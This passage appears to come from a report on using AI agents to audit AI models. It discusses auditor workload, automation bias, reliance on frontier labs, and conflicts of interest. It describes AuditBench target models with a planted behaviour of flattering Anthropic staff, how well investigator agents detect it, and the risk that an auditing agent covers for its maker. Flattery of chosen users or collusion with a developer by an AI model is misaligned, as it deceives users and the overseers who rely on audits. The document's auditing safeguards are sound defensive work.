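None of these savings frees up time for lead auditors, and their time limits the number of audits. If an agent assembled the evidence well enough to save the lead half a week per audit, leads would have time for 28 audits a year instead of 24 under the central estimate. A lead could save more time by trusting the agent's conclusions, but Barez and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

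### When a frontier lab makes the agent

AuditBench used an Anthropic model as the investigator, another copy of it as the helper, and Anthropic software to run them. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as both the researcher and the monitor for cheating. An outside auditor who worked this way would depend on a frontier lab for much of the investigation. The lab could raise its prices, withdraw the model, or change the model's behavior between the main test and the blind repeat.

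A conflict of interest also arises if the agent's maker built the assistant's base model or competes with the company that did. One AuditBench behaviour shows how hard it would be to detect favouritism by the agent. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The Claude investigator rarely discovered this through chat, probably because few investigators would think to pose as Anthropic staff, and white-box tools didn't help. When a helper set up varied conversations and the target wrote the user's messages, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. But an agent protecting its maker would have a similarly low success rate in chat.

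The labs' own audits can also miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An outside group that used the same agent with the same instructions might miss the same problems.

The consumer group could run the investigation with agents from two developers and have a person examine every important disagreement between them. It could also first test each agent on a model with a planted preference for that agent's maker. If it didn't want to send its suspicions to a lab's servers, it could run an open-weight agent on its own machines, though that agent would probably be less skilled. Whichever agent they use, the auditors should save every question, setting and result so that someone else can reproduce the finding after the lab retires the model.
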